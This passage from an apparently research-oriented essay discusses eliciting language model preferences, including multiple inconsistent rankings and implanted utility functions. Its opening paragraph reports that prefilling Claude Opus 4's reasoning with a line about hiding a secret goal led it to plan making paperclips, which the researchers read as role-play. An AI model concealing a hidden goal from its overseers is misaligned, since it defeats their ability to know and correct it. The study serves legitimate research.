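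Researchers also have to avoid creating a new character with their questions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal, which is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The line implied a character with a secret goal, and the model filled in a typical goal for such a character. An elicitation method that assumes a hidden goal could get a similar answer from a model that has none.

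### More than one ranking in the same model

Even if a model values exactly what its makers specified, it may not represent ordinary models well. Researchers usually implant one utility function, but Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that several rankings often describe a model better than one. They had seven open models compare pairs from four sets of 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. The models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

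If a model's answers came from a single ranking plus independent random noise, a model that picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

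The rule is stricter than the measure Mazeika and colleagues used, which counts circular preferences. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, breaks the rule even though its preferences are not circular.

A mixture of perfectly orderly rankings can produce such patterns. Let a model follow A > B > C in a third of its answers, B > C > A in another third and C > A > B in the rest. It will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although every ranking it uses is consistent. Chawla and colleagues fit the answers with

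P(A over B) = Σ πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 - αₖ)/(1 + exp(-(Uₖ(A) - Uₖ(B))))]

where πₖ is how often the model uses ranking k, αₖ is how often it answers at random when it does, and Uₖ gives that ranking's utilities. They then calculate an effective number of rankings. Two rankings that the model uses equally often count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.

The effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, it was one for three of the sets but about three for jokes. The highest figure, for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas, may be unreliable because the fit allowed at most five rankings, and in tests on simulated data it recovered up to four reliably but did worse with five. On new pairs, the mixture usually predicted answers at least as well as a single ranking did.

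A model can need several rankings without having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five for the populations of cities, which are a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third in two of its minor rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Mixtures also don't explain everything, since even the models that needed only one ranking broke the rule. As Chawla and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has independently confirmed that the rankings they infer correspond to anything in the models.

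If they are even partly right, a model with one implanted utility function is an unusually easy test. An estimator that assumes a single ranking could recover b almost perfectly from Buchanan and Foster's trained Llama but return a meaningless average for an ordinary model.

Implanting might also create a mixture by accident. If a Macbeth's target weight on light is -90 but its learned weight is -50, the model may have a steady but weaker dislike of light, or it may follow the target in most choices and its native liking for light in the rest. Testing pairs of flats with an extreme difference in light would help to tell these apart. A model with a steady dislike should reject the bright flat almost every time, while one with a mixture would keep picking it in a fixed share of cases. The simulated citizens' assembly has a related problem. Majority votes among people with different rankings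 can be circular, in which case no single utility function can match the target.

Researchers could instead implant a mixture, training a model to follow one utility function in 70% of its choices and another in 30%, and check whether an elicitation method finds both. This would also provide some of the independent check that Chawla and colleagues lack. However, the model might learn only the blended probability for each pair of options without ever adopting either ranking, and questions asked in separate conversations could not reveal the difference. Asking several questions in one conversation might, because a model that had adopted one ranking should keep to it throughout. Researchers would have to hide the model's earlier answers to make sure it wasn't copying them, but this might also remove whatever kept it on that ranking.
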